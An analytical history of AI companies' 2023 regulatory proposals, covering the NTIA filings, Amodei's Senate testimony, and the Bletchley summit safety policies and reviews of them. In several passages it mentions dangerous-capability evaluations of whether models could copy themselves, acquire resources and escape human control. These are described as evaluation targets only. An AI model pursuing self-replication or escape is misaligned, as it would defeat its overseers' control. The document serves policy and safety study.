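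Anthropic wanted the law to require developers to evaluate every model against a risk threshold, once researchers had established one. A model below the threshold could go on sale after a check that it met existing safety standards. If a model exceeded the threshold and its safeguards were insufficient, the developer would have to halt deployment and notify regulators, who would review the case at once. Deployment could go ahead only after appropriate safeguards had been determined.

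This is recognisably the logic of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic published three months later, although the RSP has several levels and can stop training as well as release. The filing did not say how capable a model had to be for the rule to apply, but it gave examples of what to test, such as whether a model could upload itself to the internet and earn money, design weapons or launch cyberattacks.

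Anthropic did not ask for a developer licence, but its rule comes close to one because it would have barred the release of any model that failed a test. OpenAI's licence would have applied earlier, before training, and to every model likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Anthropic also suggested that the government explore stricter measures, including "safety verification" of large new training runs and enforcement against developers who did not comply. If developers had to obtain that verification before training, it would in effect be a licence. But Anthropic presented it as a possibility to study and worried about the burden on American companies.

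Anthropic asked for large training runs to be registered. Before a run began, the developer would confidentially tell its home government the model's size and type, the total computing power, the expected completion date, the safety plan, the procedures for halting the run and the people responsible. Anthropic suggested a provisional cutoff of 10^26 floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps.

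Like Altman, it would have preferred regulation to depend on what a model can do. As a compromise, it proposed using computing power until better tests existed. That seems sensible for registration, since filling in a form for a harmless model takes a developer little effort, but a licensing rule with the same cutoff could delay one for months.

### Outside testers and the limits of Anthropic's demands

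Anthropic wanted the law to require outside red teaming before any advanced system is released. NIST could organise it centrally, or independent researchers could do it if given access to the models. But most people with the necessary skills worked for AI companies, so Anthropic asked the government to establish good outside testing before making it a condition of release.

Since November 2022, Anthropic had worked with the Alignment Research Center to test whether Anthropic's model could "survive and spread" by copying itself and acquiring resources. The center had also tested GPT-4. Anthropic reported that the auditors still depended heavily on its staff, who knew best how to draw out the model's abilities.

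Anthropic also explained why ordinary customer access is not enough for an auditor. A model may perform a task only after fine-tuning (further training on relevant examples), which a malicious user could do. An auditor who has the model's weights can try the same thing, but may also leak them. Anthropic was building a service through which the centre could fine-tune the model without seeing the weights. This account of auditing is much more concrete than OpenAI's.

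In its filing, Anthropic asked for mandatory tests and a threshold, but it also urged policymakers not to define "static standards", at least in the near term. It wanted auditors and companies to treat the search for hidden abilities as joint research rather than a compliance exercise, with auditors setting the goals and companies helping to test their own systems. It is hard to see how a model could fail this kind of research in a way that would justify halting its release. Anthropic's answer was to do the research first and impose the mandate later, but it gave no date for the mandate. A legislator could therefore cite the filing in support of either acting soon or waiting.

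Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of cooperation between rival companies were legal under antitrust law. Companies that agree to hold back a product may be breaking that law, even if they do so for safety. Anthropic also supported protection for whistleblowers who report serious violations to the government after trying internal channels.

Anthropic opposed a legal requirement for explainable models because no company could yet fully explain how a large model reached its answers. It asked for research grants instead. It wanted mandatory disclosures to reveal as little proprietary information as possible. It also objected to rules that would make developers solely liable for harm, since customers and users also make choices. But it thought carefully tailored liability could encourage companies to look for and disclose weaknesses by penalising those that didn't.

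### Google's hub-and-spoke model

Google proposed a "hub-and-spoke" approach. The hub would be a central body such as NIST, which develops technical guidance on AI risks. The spokes would be existing regulators, each overseeing AI in its own industry. Reason's *Google Comes Out Against a 'Department of A.I.'* treated this as Google DeepMind's position too.

Google wanted regulators to rely on the powers they already had and to clarify, where necessary, how these covered AI. If a bank used a model to help decide on loans, for example, NIST would advise on how to measure the model's errors and bias, and financial regulators would apply that advice under the lending laws they already enforce. If a hospital used the same model to help diagnose patients, health regulators would oversee it under different rules.

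Google argued against a "Department of AI" on the grounds that finance and health care raise different problems, and that regulators with experience of each would do better than a new agency issuing "upstream rules that are not adaptable to the diverse contexts" of use. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, gave a similar explanation, PYMNTS reported. Reason, a libertarian magazine that supported the filing, added that requiring licences before release would delay the benefits of AI or deny them to the public.

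According to Search Engine Journal, Google cited its published AI principles and its internal risk and fairness assessments as examples of its own practice. It agreed that audits and certifications could provide assurance but stressed that they were hard to carry out. It wanted the heaviest measures to apply only to high-risk AI.

The expertise argument is convincing for loans and diagnoses. For general-purpose models, it has the same weakness as IBM's proposal in May, since banking and hospital regulators would have little reason to test whether a new model could help someone make pathogens. A hub might do that testing, but the Washington Examiner's *A ‘Department of AI’?* pointed out that NIST lacks enforcement authority. Consumer Reports preferred the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court.

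Like Google, the Washington advocacy group Public Knowledge (2023) proposed relying on existing agencies, in a "hybrid approach" that would combine sector regulators with other measures. In its filing, OpenAI also called sector-specific rules a critical part of accountability.

Press coverage made the split between Google and OpenAI look slightly wider than it was. Newsio's *Google challenges OpenAI's calls for government A.I. czar* (2023) contrasted Google's filing with the agency Altman had proposed in spoken remarks, but OpenAI's filing did not ask for that agency. The companies did disagree about whether the government should control the creation of powerful models as well as their use.

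### Who would test, and what would follow a failure

The Google column below follows from its general design, in which the answers depend on the industry and its regulator.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The developer, with outside testers it selects; the role of auditors left open | The developer, outside red-teamers and vetted auditors | Companies, under the oversight of sector regulators |
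| Who sees the results | The public, through system cards; no recipient named for licensees' risk assessments | Vetted auditors see details; companies must disclose results, but not always publicly | Sector regulators, as far as their powers allow |
| What happens on failure | Not specified, though a licence implies that officials could refuse it | Deployment halts, regulators review the model and require stronger safeguards | Whatever penalties existing law provides |

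OpenAI proposed the control that would apply earliest, but did not describe what would count as failure. Anthropic described a failure and its consequences, but both depended on a threshold that researchers had not yet found. Google's plan required the least new legislation, so the government could have started on it soonest, but it offered the least protection against a dangerous model that no sector regulator was responsible for.

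### What NTIA recommended in March 2024

NTIA published its conclusions in March 2024 in the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, with Ellen P. Goodman as principal author. Goodman (2024) describes accountability as a chain in which companies disclose information, independent evaluators use it to check the companies' systems, and regulation, lawsuits or customers then impose consequences. She adds that disclosure alone does not make a company accountable. This is a problem for OpenAI's list of practices, which put system cards first and gave no outside party the power to impose consequences.

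The report made eight recommendations to the federal government. It went further on testing than OpenAI's cautious remarks about audits. It said agencies should use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk models and systems, as needed. Evaluation or certification should be mandatory in some circumstances, and for some models it should start before release and continue afterwards. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) reported that NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, also thought the government should require independent audits of the riskiest systems.

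NTIA described the report as covering "pre-release certification (or licensing) in some cases". But the eight recommendations, as summarised in the report, do not include a licence to train a model or enforcement through computing providers. NTIA also judges risk differently from OpenAI. It considers how and where people use a system and whether the system could harm their rights or safety, so a hiring tool might need an audit even if a more capable model in a harmless use did not.

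NTIA adopted the idea of registries but suggested using them for high-risk deployments, harmful incidents and completed audits. Anthropic had wanted a confidential registry of planned training runs. By then the government had less need for one, because an executive order President Biden signed in October 2023 already required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic had suggested the same figure, though this does not show that its filing was the source.

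Goodman left open whether to create a new regulator, saying the government needed the capacity to set common baseline requirements across industries, "whether located in existing agencies or new bodies". This resembles Google's hub but with a larger role. Google had wanted the hub to inform other regulators, while the cross-sector work here could include reviewing and certifying high-risk systems or models before release, according to Wiley Connect's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*, a law firm's summary.

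NTIA's recommendations matched Anthropic's requests most closely on public funding. NTIA recommended federal support for research on testing, computing infrastructure for evaluators, and training more evaluators. Its *Requisites for AI Accountability* reported that commenters saw a shortage of qualified evaluators, as Anthropic had. NTIA did not recommend the antitrust guidance Anthropic had requested, and it called for more work on liability rather than proposing a particular rule.

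The recommendations also included model and system cards as one way to inform the public. But NTIA wanted standard disclosures that could cover a system's architecture, training data, tests and limits, while OpenAI had declined to publish GPT-4's architecture. NTIA ran a separate consultation on models with openly available weights.

NTIA could not impose any of this itself. Goodman noted that some agencies already had the power to require independent evaluations, while others might need new powers. The government could act sooner through its own spending, and the report recommended that it require sound AI risk management from contractors and grant recipients.

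## Anthropic's proposal for mandatory tests at the Senate hearing of July 2023

On 25 July 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Senate to require new AI models to pass safety tests before release. He testified under oath to the Judiciary subcommittee that had heard Altman in May. The other witnesses were Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, a pioneer of neural networks who shared the 2018 Turing Award, and Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley.

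In June, Anthropic had wanted research to come first and mandatory standards later, with no date set. At the July hearing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Amodei told Senator Hawley that he would "really target 2025, 2026" for having tests in place. He wanted them that soon because Anthropic expected AI models to become seriously useful to makers of biological weapons at about that time.

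Anthropic would not publish its RSP for another eight weeks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) described the company's research and Claude 2, the model it had released that month. Anthropic trained its models partly by "constitutional AI", in which the developer writes down principles and trains the model to follow them. It had also red-teamed its models, submitted them to independent evaluators and joined the White House commitments four days before the hearing. Amodei admitted that these measures were "still far from perfect". He did not name a test result that would have led Anthropic to withhold Claude 2.

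### From faster chips to biological weapons

Amodei began his argument with the speed of AI progress. He roughly measured an AI system's power by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was doubling about once a year.

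He did not multiply the three rates together. Doing so gives annual growth of 2 × 1.4 × 2, or nearly sixfold, at the slow end and 5 × 2 × 2, or twentyfold, at the fast end. The product would be about 31 to 400 times its 2023 level after two years, and about 180 to 8,000 times after three. It is essentially the quantity that Anthropic later called effective compute in the RSP.

These figures measure the inputs to a model, and Amodei relied on experience to connect them to what a model can do. At OpenAI in 2018, he had helped to document that models improve smoothly with scale, and he had seen this continue since. He recalled that two years before the hearing, people had thought it absurd that an AI system might tell a good joke. His experience is good evidence that models would keep improving, but much weaker evidence about when one could help someone make a pathogen.

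Amodei concluded that Congress should write rules for the technology of two or three years ahead, and he sorted the risks by when he expected them:

- Short-term risks already existed or soon would. They included bias, factual errors, misinformation, and breaches of privacy and copyright.
- Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when models might be good enough at science and engineering for people to cause large-scale destruction with them, above all in biology.
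- Long-term risks would come from models that act on their own and escape human control, in the extreme case threatening humanity as a whole.

Dario Amodei wanted senators to concentrate on medium-term risks. Long-term risks seemed to him too abstract to make policy about directly, and he suggested that governments could practise on the nearer ones. He told Senator Blumenthal that the risks from truly autonomous models might not be much further away than biological risks.

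### The biosecurity study

The two-to-three-year forecast for biology was based on a study Anthropic had conducted with outside biosecurity experts over the previous six months. They tested whether current AI systems could supply the knowledge for some of the harder steps in making a biological weapon. Some steps require specialist knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google, and Amodei thought this was one of the things keeping the public safe.

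Amodei reported that the systems could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from them, he saw a substantial risk that in two to three years models would fill in all the missing pieces unless developers put suitable safeguards in place. This would give many more people the technical ability to attempt a large-scale attack.

Nobody could check this from the testimony, because Amodei did not give the number of experts, the models or tasks they used, how often the answers were right, or how well people did with a search engine alone. He acknowledged that he was describing the findings at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He also wrote that all the officials and private researchers Anthropic had briefed had found the results "disquieting", which senators could not check from the testimony either.

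Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of the steps a model can supply would help an attacker. But that does not explain why Amodei left out the number of experts or the overall error rate. Without even a rough score for 2023, an outsider could not tell how close models were to supplying "all the missing pieces".

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, gave the senators a more detailed account, citing an exercise with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Within an hour, chatbots had suggested four potential pandemic pathogens, explained how to generate them from synthetic DNA and named suppliers unlikely to screen orders. But Russell did not mention a comparison group, so his account does not show how far the students would have got with a search engine.

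Anthropic had already responded to its findings by training its models to be less likely to answer dangerous biological questions and building systems to detect and block users who asked them. It was also piloting a process for warning other AI companies about such risks. Amodei did not think this was enough, because a less responsible group could build its own model, steal one or adapt one whose weights were freely available.

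### The projection against the evidence of 2025 and 2026

Two to three years from the hearing was July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic took its first major precaution slightly earlier, in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards of the RSP. It had not established that the model had crossed the threshold for biological and other mass-casualty weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. In July 2025, OpenAI also acted as a precaution, treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

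These decisions are consistent with Amodei's forecast of a substantial risk, but they do not show that the models had supplied every missing piece. Each company was also judging its own tests.

His worry about less careful developers also had some support. In a written question that Anthropic (2025) answered after a House hearing, Representative Haley Stevens recalled the company's testimony that, in its tests, the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 model could answer questions about biological weapons. A model that answers such questions lacks one safeguard, though its answers might not work in a laboratory.

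The most direct evidence on laboratory work came in February 2026, when the research organisation Active Site published a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. They attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic code. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

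The trial is evidence against the idea that a mid-2025 chatbot could turn an amateur into a competent virologist. A lack of hands-on skill seems to have stopped most people in both groups, whereas Amodei had described a shortage of knowledge. But so few participants finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect. It also did not test trained biologists who lack one specialism, and they might gain far more from a model's advice. Its models came from the start of Amodei's window, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with the much stronger models of 2026. Amodei therefore predicted well when developers would need to take precautions, but his forecast that many more people would be able to make biological weapons remains unproven.

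### The three requests

Amodei first asked the government to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines and chips to the trained models on companies' servers. Developers of frontier models would have to meet strict cybersecurity standards. Anthropic had told the government and other laboratories which security practices it considered good, and was moving to adopt them.

Senator Hawley treated the supply chain mainly as an issue of competition with China and asked about banning Chinese components. Amodei said he knew little about that and was more concerned about American technology ending up in the wrong hands. He also thought moving chip production to the United States might take five to seven years, too slow for a danger he expected in two or three. Better security for model weights could start immediately.

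Amodei's second request was for a "testing and auditing regime". New models would have to pass rigorous safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and before release. The checkpoints were meant to reveal a dangerous ability before training had gone too far. The tests would give priority to biology, cybersecurity and radiological materials, and could also cover bias, misinformation, child safety and whether a model could escape human control. In his spoken statement, Amodei added that third parties and the government's own national security experts should carry out some of the tests.

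Amodei's third request was for Congress to help improve the tests by funding NIST and a proposed National AI Research Resource, which would let academics study large models. He warned, as Anthropic had in June, that the science was immature, and added that it was hard to discover everything a model might do wrong without first releasing it widely. He told Blumenthal that any system of rules would be "a rubber stamp" without reliable measurement.

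The second and third requests conflict, because Amodei wanted a pass mark within about two years while conceding that the tests it would depend on were poor. He accepted that regulators would probably clear some models that later turned out to be unsafe, "perhaps repeatedly", and agreed with Blumenthal that they would need a way to recall or modify those models. An error in testing would be far more serious for an open model, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Amodei did not think the open models released so far were especially dangerous, but he thought larger ones could be.

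Blumenthal asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers, since one company had apparently used graduate students where Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise. He was more concerned with making sure officials could replace a test once they learned it did not work, much as early aviation regulators had to keep learning why aircraft crashed. This is a sensible way to run an immature science, but it makes the law hard to draft because Congress would have to give somebody the power to change the pass mark.

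Amodei did not settle who would enforce the tests. In writing, he suggested that NIST oversee the process, but NIST had no power to block a release. When Hawley asked for his main recommendations, Amodei said he was open to either a new agency or wider powers for an existing one, provided it happened fast.

He also left the scope unclear. He proposed the regime for "new and more powerful models", but wrote a few lines later that legislation could mandate the tests for "all models". He did not explain whether models would be tested with their safeguards switched on, which could determine whether they passed.

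### Beyond the White House commitments

The companies that signed the White House commitments had not promised to withhold a model that did badly in tests. Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable", and Russell noted that the companies had promised only to "give significant attention" to several of the worst dangers.

Amodei's proposal would also have applied to companies that had not signed the voluntary promises, and it would have barred any developer, including Anthropic, from releasing a model that failed the tests. He presented this as the natural next step after the promises, in which Anthropic had just agreed to run tests, though it was a large step.

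Amodei wrote that, because AI systems were so hard to control, there was a real possibility that rigorous standards would cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped that companies would instead compete to be the first to meet the standards.

This concession is unusual for a company seeking customers and investors, and it went further than anything Altman had offered in May. A slowdown would have hurt Anthropic less than it sounds, because a legal standard would have slowed its American rivals too, and Anthropic had already spent six months learning how to test for the risk at the top of the list. Amodei also expected the supply-chain measures to give the United States enough of a lead that it could accept strict rules at home. If those measures failed, a slowdown would be harder to justify, since he had also told the senators that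 giving up the technology would hand its power to America's adversaries.

The senators did not press Amodei on any of this. Hawley was more interested in who would control the technology and asked him about Google, which had reportedly invested $300 million in Anthropic for a stake of at least 10%. Amodei said those figures sounded broadly correct and that Google controlled no board seats. When Amodei said that Anthropic trained its models to behave ethically, Hawley replied that what counts as ethical depends on who owns the model.

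Senator Richard Blumenthal did not expect the industry to pause during what he called a gold rush. He wanted "a cop on the AI beat" and asked whether companies should have to report serious failures, as airlines do. All three witnesses agreed, and Amodei saw no conflict between such a requirement and innovation. In *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, Blumenthal's office publicised Amodei's support for incident reporting and his warning about open models, but left out his request that models be required to pass tests.

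### What Bengio and Russell asked for

Both professors wanted more government control than Amodei did. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) proposed licences for companies and individuals with access to highly capable systems. Developers would register models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, document their safety work before training and before release, and submit to independent audits. Governments would ban powerful systems that were "not convincingly safe", using criminal law if necessary. An international treaty and a UN agency would set common rules.

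Bengio recognised that licences could concentrate power in a few companies, which had been the main criticism of Altman's proposal in May. He wanted a substantial share of the licensed organisations to be bound to serve the public, either by public funding or by a duty to pursue public goals. This would prevent the existing companies from being the only licence holders, though it would not make it easier for a commercial newcomer to get a licence.

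He told Blumenthal that the right regulation might make a rogue AI about 100 times less likely. He called this his own calculation but did not show it, so the figure is best read as a statement of confidence. He also expected some people to break any rules, so he wanted non-profit laboratories in several countries to develop defences against dangerous AI.

Russell thought effective regulation required licensing providers and registering their systems. He argued that this need not be a great burden, since an American restaurant needs about ten permits and some 50,000 new restaurants open every year. Like Bengio, he wanted a dedicated agency. A company would have to show that its system met safety requirements before selling it, and he said "if that's not possible, so be it".

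Russell conceded that nobody could yet write a test that would identify, for a ban, only the systems threatening human survival. He therefore proposed a list of unacceptable behaviours, including breaking into other computers, self-replication, helping terrorists make biological weapons and defaming real people. If a system did any of these things, its provider would have to withdraw it until the provider could show that the behaviour would never happen again. He thought the threat of bankruptcy would push companies to build systems they understood.

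Russell's plan depends less than Amodei's on a good predictive test, because regulators can act on what a system has done, though for biological weapons that may be too late. The defamation rule is so strict that regulators would have had to take ChatGPT off the market at once, since Russell's own statement described it inventing accusations against real people. He was prepared to accept that, but few legislators would have been, and a recall rule that Congress would be unwilling to enforce would give companies little incentive to change.

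### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a short outline for a federal AI law. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. The body could audit applicants. To keep a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and incident reporting.

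The outline drew more on the professors and on Altman's spoken answers in May than on Amodei's statement. Blumenthal had already listed licences and outside testing among his proposals at the July hearing before any witness spoke. Because he and Hawley named GPT-4, their licence would have covered a product already on sale, whereas OpenAI had asked for licences only for future, more capable models.

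The senators largely left out Amodei's central idea. They required a company to have a testing programme, but did not say that a model must pass or which result would make the company lose its licence. The oversight body might have filled this gap with detailed rules, or it might have accepted evidence that the company had run some tests and recorded the results.

The framework did match his request on the supply chain by proposing export controls on advanced models and chips. It also proposed letting people harmed by AI sue, which Hawley had wanted since May. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed it in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on 12 September, but Congress did not enact it.

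### What Anthropic put into its own policy

Anthropic published the RSP a week after Smith's testimony, and much of it resembled what Amodei had proposed in July. He had asked for checks at regular points during training, and Anthropic now required them of itself. He had also wanted tests of whether a model could escape control, and the RSP included tasks designed to reveal early signs of a model copying and sustaining itself. The cybersecurity standards he had recommended for all frontier developers became the core of the ASL-3 containment measures. The RSP's promise to pause corresponded to the slowdown discussed in July.

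Anthropic's own framework dropped the government's role in testing and left Anthropic to judge its own results. A company cannot give a federal agency powers that Congress has not granted, so Anthropic could hardly have included a legally binding pass mark. It could have let an outside body decide whether a model had passed, but it did not.

NIST gained a role in testing Anthropic's models through a voluntary agreement. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) told a House committee that the company had signed a memorandum with NIST on national security testing in August 2024. In 2025, Anthropic asked Congress to give permanent legal authority to the NIST centre that evaluates frontier models. Neither step required a model to pass a test. Anthropic for a time preferred laws requiring companies to publish their own safety policies, but later returned to something close to Amodei's original request.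 Quartz (2026) reported that the company was asking Congress to require independent tests of the most powerful models and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases.

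## Safety policies written for the UK's AI Safety Summit, autumn 2023

In September 2023, Britain's Technology Secretary, Michelle Donelan, asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. One question was about "responsible capability scaling", which roughly means deciding in advance which safeguards more capable models will need. Anthropic could answer with the RSP, which it had published in September and which was already in force. OpenAI was still writing its policy, and Google DeepMind mostly described the committees and reviews it already had.

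### The request and the government's list of practices

The UK government asked AI developers about their safety policies in nine areas. Six of these, including red teaming, security for model weights and labels for AI-generated material, overlapped with the White House commitments of July, while responsible capability scaling was new. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published their answers on 27 October, and the government later added a policy from Inflection.

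The same day, the UK government published its own list of good practices, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which combines things some companies already did with ideas from academics and civil society. Seven of the practices concern responsible capability scaling, and a company that adopted them all would proceed roughly as follows.

Before training a model, the company assesses the risks the model might pose. It has already set "risk thresholds", each with its own safeguards, and it continues past a threshold only if those safeguards are in place. Otherwise it pauses training or restricts access to the model. Once the safeguards are working, it checks how much risk remains. It also matches the safeguards to the model's planned use, since it can reverse a small internal trial but not a release of the weights. It shares its risk assessments with governments and other AI companies,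 makes named people responsible for key decisions, and lets outsiders verify that it is following the policy.

The government wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. It also wanted companies to notify the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before release. Anthropic had not promised either notification in its RSP.

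The safety practices listed by the UK government were not compulsory. It called the list a "potential menu" and wrote that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them. In the government's press release *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, Ian Hogarth, who chaired its Frontier AI Taskforce, described greater transparency as "a first step" towards assurance that companies were acting responsibly. *On the UK Summit*, a commentary written just after the event, welcomed the publication of the policies because outsiders could now compare the companies and press for better policies or for government action.

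### What the three companies submitted

Anthropic first gave its answers in a letter of 5 October, according to its *Our response to the UK Government’s internal AI safety policy enquiries*. Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a set of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting", and the promise to pause as the policy's main commitment.

Anthropic also said it expected this promise to speed up safety work. If the company could not train a stronger model until it had solved certain safety problems, everyone who wanted that model would have a reason to help solve them. Staff could use the best models from the level below in that work. Anthropic hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies and that competition would lead to a "race to the top". The incentive works only if solving the problem is the easiest way to resume training. Anthropic's board could also amend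 the policy, so under commercial pressure the company could change a requirement instead of meeting it.

OpenAI (2023) wrote that it was "developing" a Risk-Informed Development Policy, which it had renamed the Preparedness Framework by the time it published the text in December. In the summit document, OpenAI named the kinds of risk it would later grade under the framework, but it set no thresholds and did not promise to pause. It avoided the word "scaling" because a model's abilities can increase dramatically without much increase in scale, for instance through better algorithms. Its disagreement with Anthropic was mostly about the name, since Anthropic's definition of scaling included algorithmic improvements.

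The most concrete check OpenAI could cite was a Deployment Safety Board it ran with Microsoft. Either company needed the board's approval to release a model above a certain capability threshold, and GPT-4 was the first model the board reviewed. The board had no say over training. OpenAI did not disclose the threshold or explain what would lead the board to refuse approval, and Microsoft, as a major investor in OpenAI, had a financial interest in the board's decisions.

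OpenAI was more forthcoming about past tests. It reported that the Alignment Research Center had found early versions of GPT-4 ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources, a result Altman had left out of his Senate testimony in May. Red-teamers had also compared GPT-4 with search engines on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model shortened their research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone obtain such a weapon. It had not yet specified how much help would be too much, which a safety framework would have to do.

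Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* begins its answer on scaling with the AI Principles that Google adopted in 2018. Under these principles, Google will not build technologies likely to cause overall harm, but it may accept a material risk of harm if it believes the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. At Google DeepMind, a dedicated team works with developers to assess models that may pose ethical or safety risks. A Responsibility and Safety Council of senior leaders then recommends whether to proceed and on what conditions.

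For more dangerous future models, Google DeepMind was only "exploring" a system of risk categories. Before training a model, staff would assign it to a category by comparing its projected performance with that of earlier models and adding a margin for error. After training, they would apply that category's precautions unless an expert committee agreed to relax them. This was more cautious in one respect than the RSP, under which Anthropic would treat a model as ASL-2 until a test indicated otherwise.

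Google DeepMind did not commit to the system, define the categories or promise to pause. It wanted frontier developers to follow a shared process, and agreeing on one takes longer than acting alone. Google DeepMind (2024) later wrote that its Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, broadly follows the responsible capability scaling approach.

All three companies might have acted responsibly if they had discovered on the day of the summit that a model in training could really help someone make a biological weapon, but only Anthropic had told the public beforehand what it would do. It had promised to stop training unless its ASL-3 containment measures were ready. OpenAI had published no rule about training, though it would have needed the joint board's approval to release the model. Google DeepMind's council could have recommended stopping.

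### Amodei's argument that the RSP was a prototype

In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Amodei told the governments at Bletchley that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) "are not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He argued that models improve predictably in general as computing power grows, but nobody can reliably predict when one will acquire a particular skill, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon. A legislator therefore cannot set a sensible date for stricter safeguards. Amodei's solution was the RSP's "if-then" rule, which ties safeguards to test results instead.

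Nobody had much experience of running such a rule, and Amodei thought companies could supply it. He described a path from private policy to binding law:

1. A company adopts a policy and learns by using it which commitments work in practice.
2. Other companies write their own versions and improve on the idea.
3. Governments combine the strongest parts of these policies into "well-crafted testing and auditing regimes" that hold companies to account.

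He wanted governments to do their part at the same time as the companies rather than wait for them to finish. He also did not want lawmakers to copy Anthropic's text, which he called a first attempt and "almost certainly imperfect in a bunch of ways".

Amodei said he had spent 10–20% of his time on the RSP for three months, and one of his co-founders had spent half of theirs. He said Anthropic had built the policy's requirements into its research and product plans, so missing a safety deadline could delay training or a product launch. It had also had to recruit much faster in security and red teaming to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. These details can help a regulator estimate how much work a rule would create.

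A company's own policy is much less informative about enforcement. Anthropic could learn how often to test a model and how long better security takes, but not how a company behaves when an official orders it to stop and it disagrees. Companies are also unlikely to try the measures they most dislike, such as a licence that an agency can withdraw, so governments will miss those measures if they choose only from what companies have tried.

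Amodei's request at Bletchley was vaguer than the one he made to the Senate in July, when he asked for mandatory tests by 2025 or 2026. This time he gave no date and did not say whether a regulator should be able to block a release. He expected stronger forms of accountability to become necessary as the risks grew. In October 2024, Anthropic argued at greater length for enforceable rules in *The case for targeted regulation*.

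He described the RSP as stricter than its text on one point. He told the summit that an ASL-3 model on sale must "never" produce information that increases the risk of biological or similar weapons, even when world experts and AI engineers try to extract it. The written policy required only that experts fail to extract seriously dangerous help during a limited period of red teaming. An auditor could check whether a company had met the written standard, but testing could not prove that a model would never produce such information.

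### How outside reviewers scored the policies

Four days after the companies published their answers, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge compared them with the government's list in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues. Fifteen researchers in AI safety, regulation and forecasting divided the list into 42 practices. They gave each company two points for a practice it clearly met, one for a practice it might meet and none for a practice it failed to meet. At least two people checked every score. The researchers then converted each company's total, out of a possible 84 points, into a percentage.

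Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies the risks of highly capable AI, ranked the companies on the merits of their policies after a quick reading. His ranking appeared in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). Matthew Gray read the policies more closely and added his own ranking.

| Company | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues: share of points | MIRI: Soares's rank | MIRI: Gray's rank |
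|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 1 | Joint 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 3 | 3 |
| Microsoft | 75% | 4 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 2 | Joint 1 |
| Amazon | 58% | 5 | 5 |
| Meta | 48% | 6 | 6 |

Anthropic did particularly well on responsible capability scaling in the Leverhulme review because it was the only company that had published a policy. Google DeepMind and OpenAI lost points there because they hadn't finished theirs. Most of the points Anthropic lost were for training data, where it had apparently read a question about data in general as being only about its users' data.

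The percentages are a poor guide to how well each company would handle a dangerous model, because all 42 practices counted equally and only seven concerned responsible capability scaling. A company with no points on those seven and full marks elsewhere would have scored 83%, slightly more than Anthropic. The gap between Google DeepMind and OpenAI is about one point out of 84. Anthropic wrote its answers three weeks before the government published the list, so it may have lost some points for omitting details it had not been asked for. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues called their work a rapid review, invited criticism and published the spreadsheet so that readers could change the scores.

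Soares was much harsher. He would have given every company an F, though "some get a much higher F grade than others". He dismissed Google DeepMind's submission as "low-content corporate platitudes". Gray had a higher opinion of it because the company had at least mentioned bioweapons, which Microsoft had not. But he noticed that when Google DeepMind discussed monitoring the use of AlphaFold, its protein-structure prediction system, it counted the benefits to researchers and did not say whether anyone was using the system to design something harmful.

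Gray also doubted that anyone could learn much from such documents alone, since a company's record matters more than its answers to a questionnaire. Soares wanted governments to appoint independent actuaries to estimate the risk each company posed, and these estimates could help decide whether a company should be allowed to continue.

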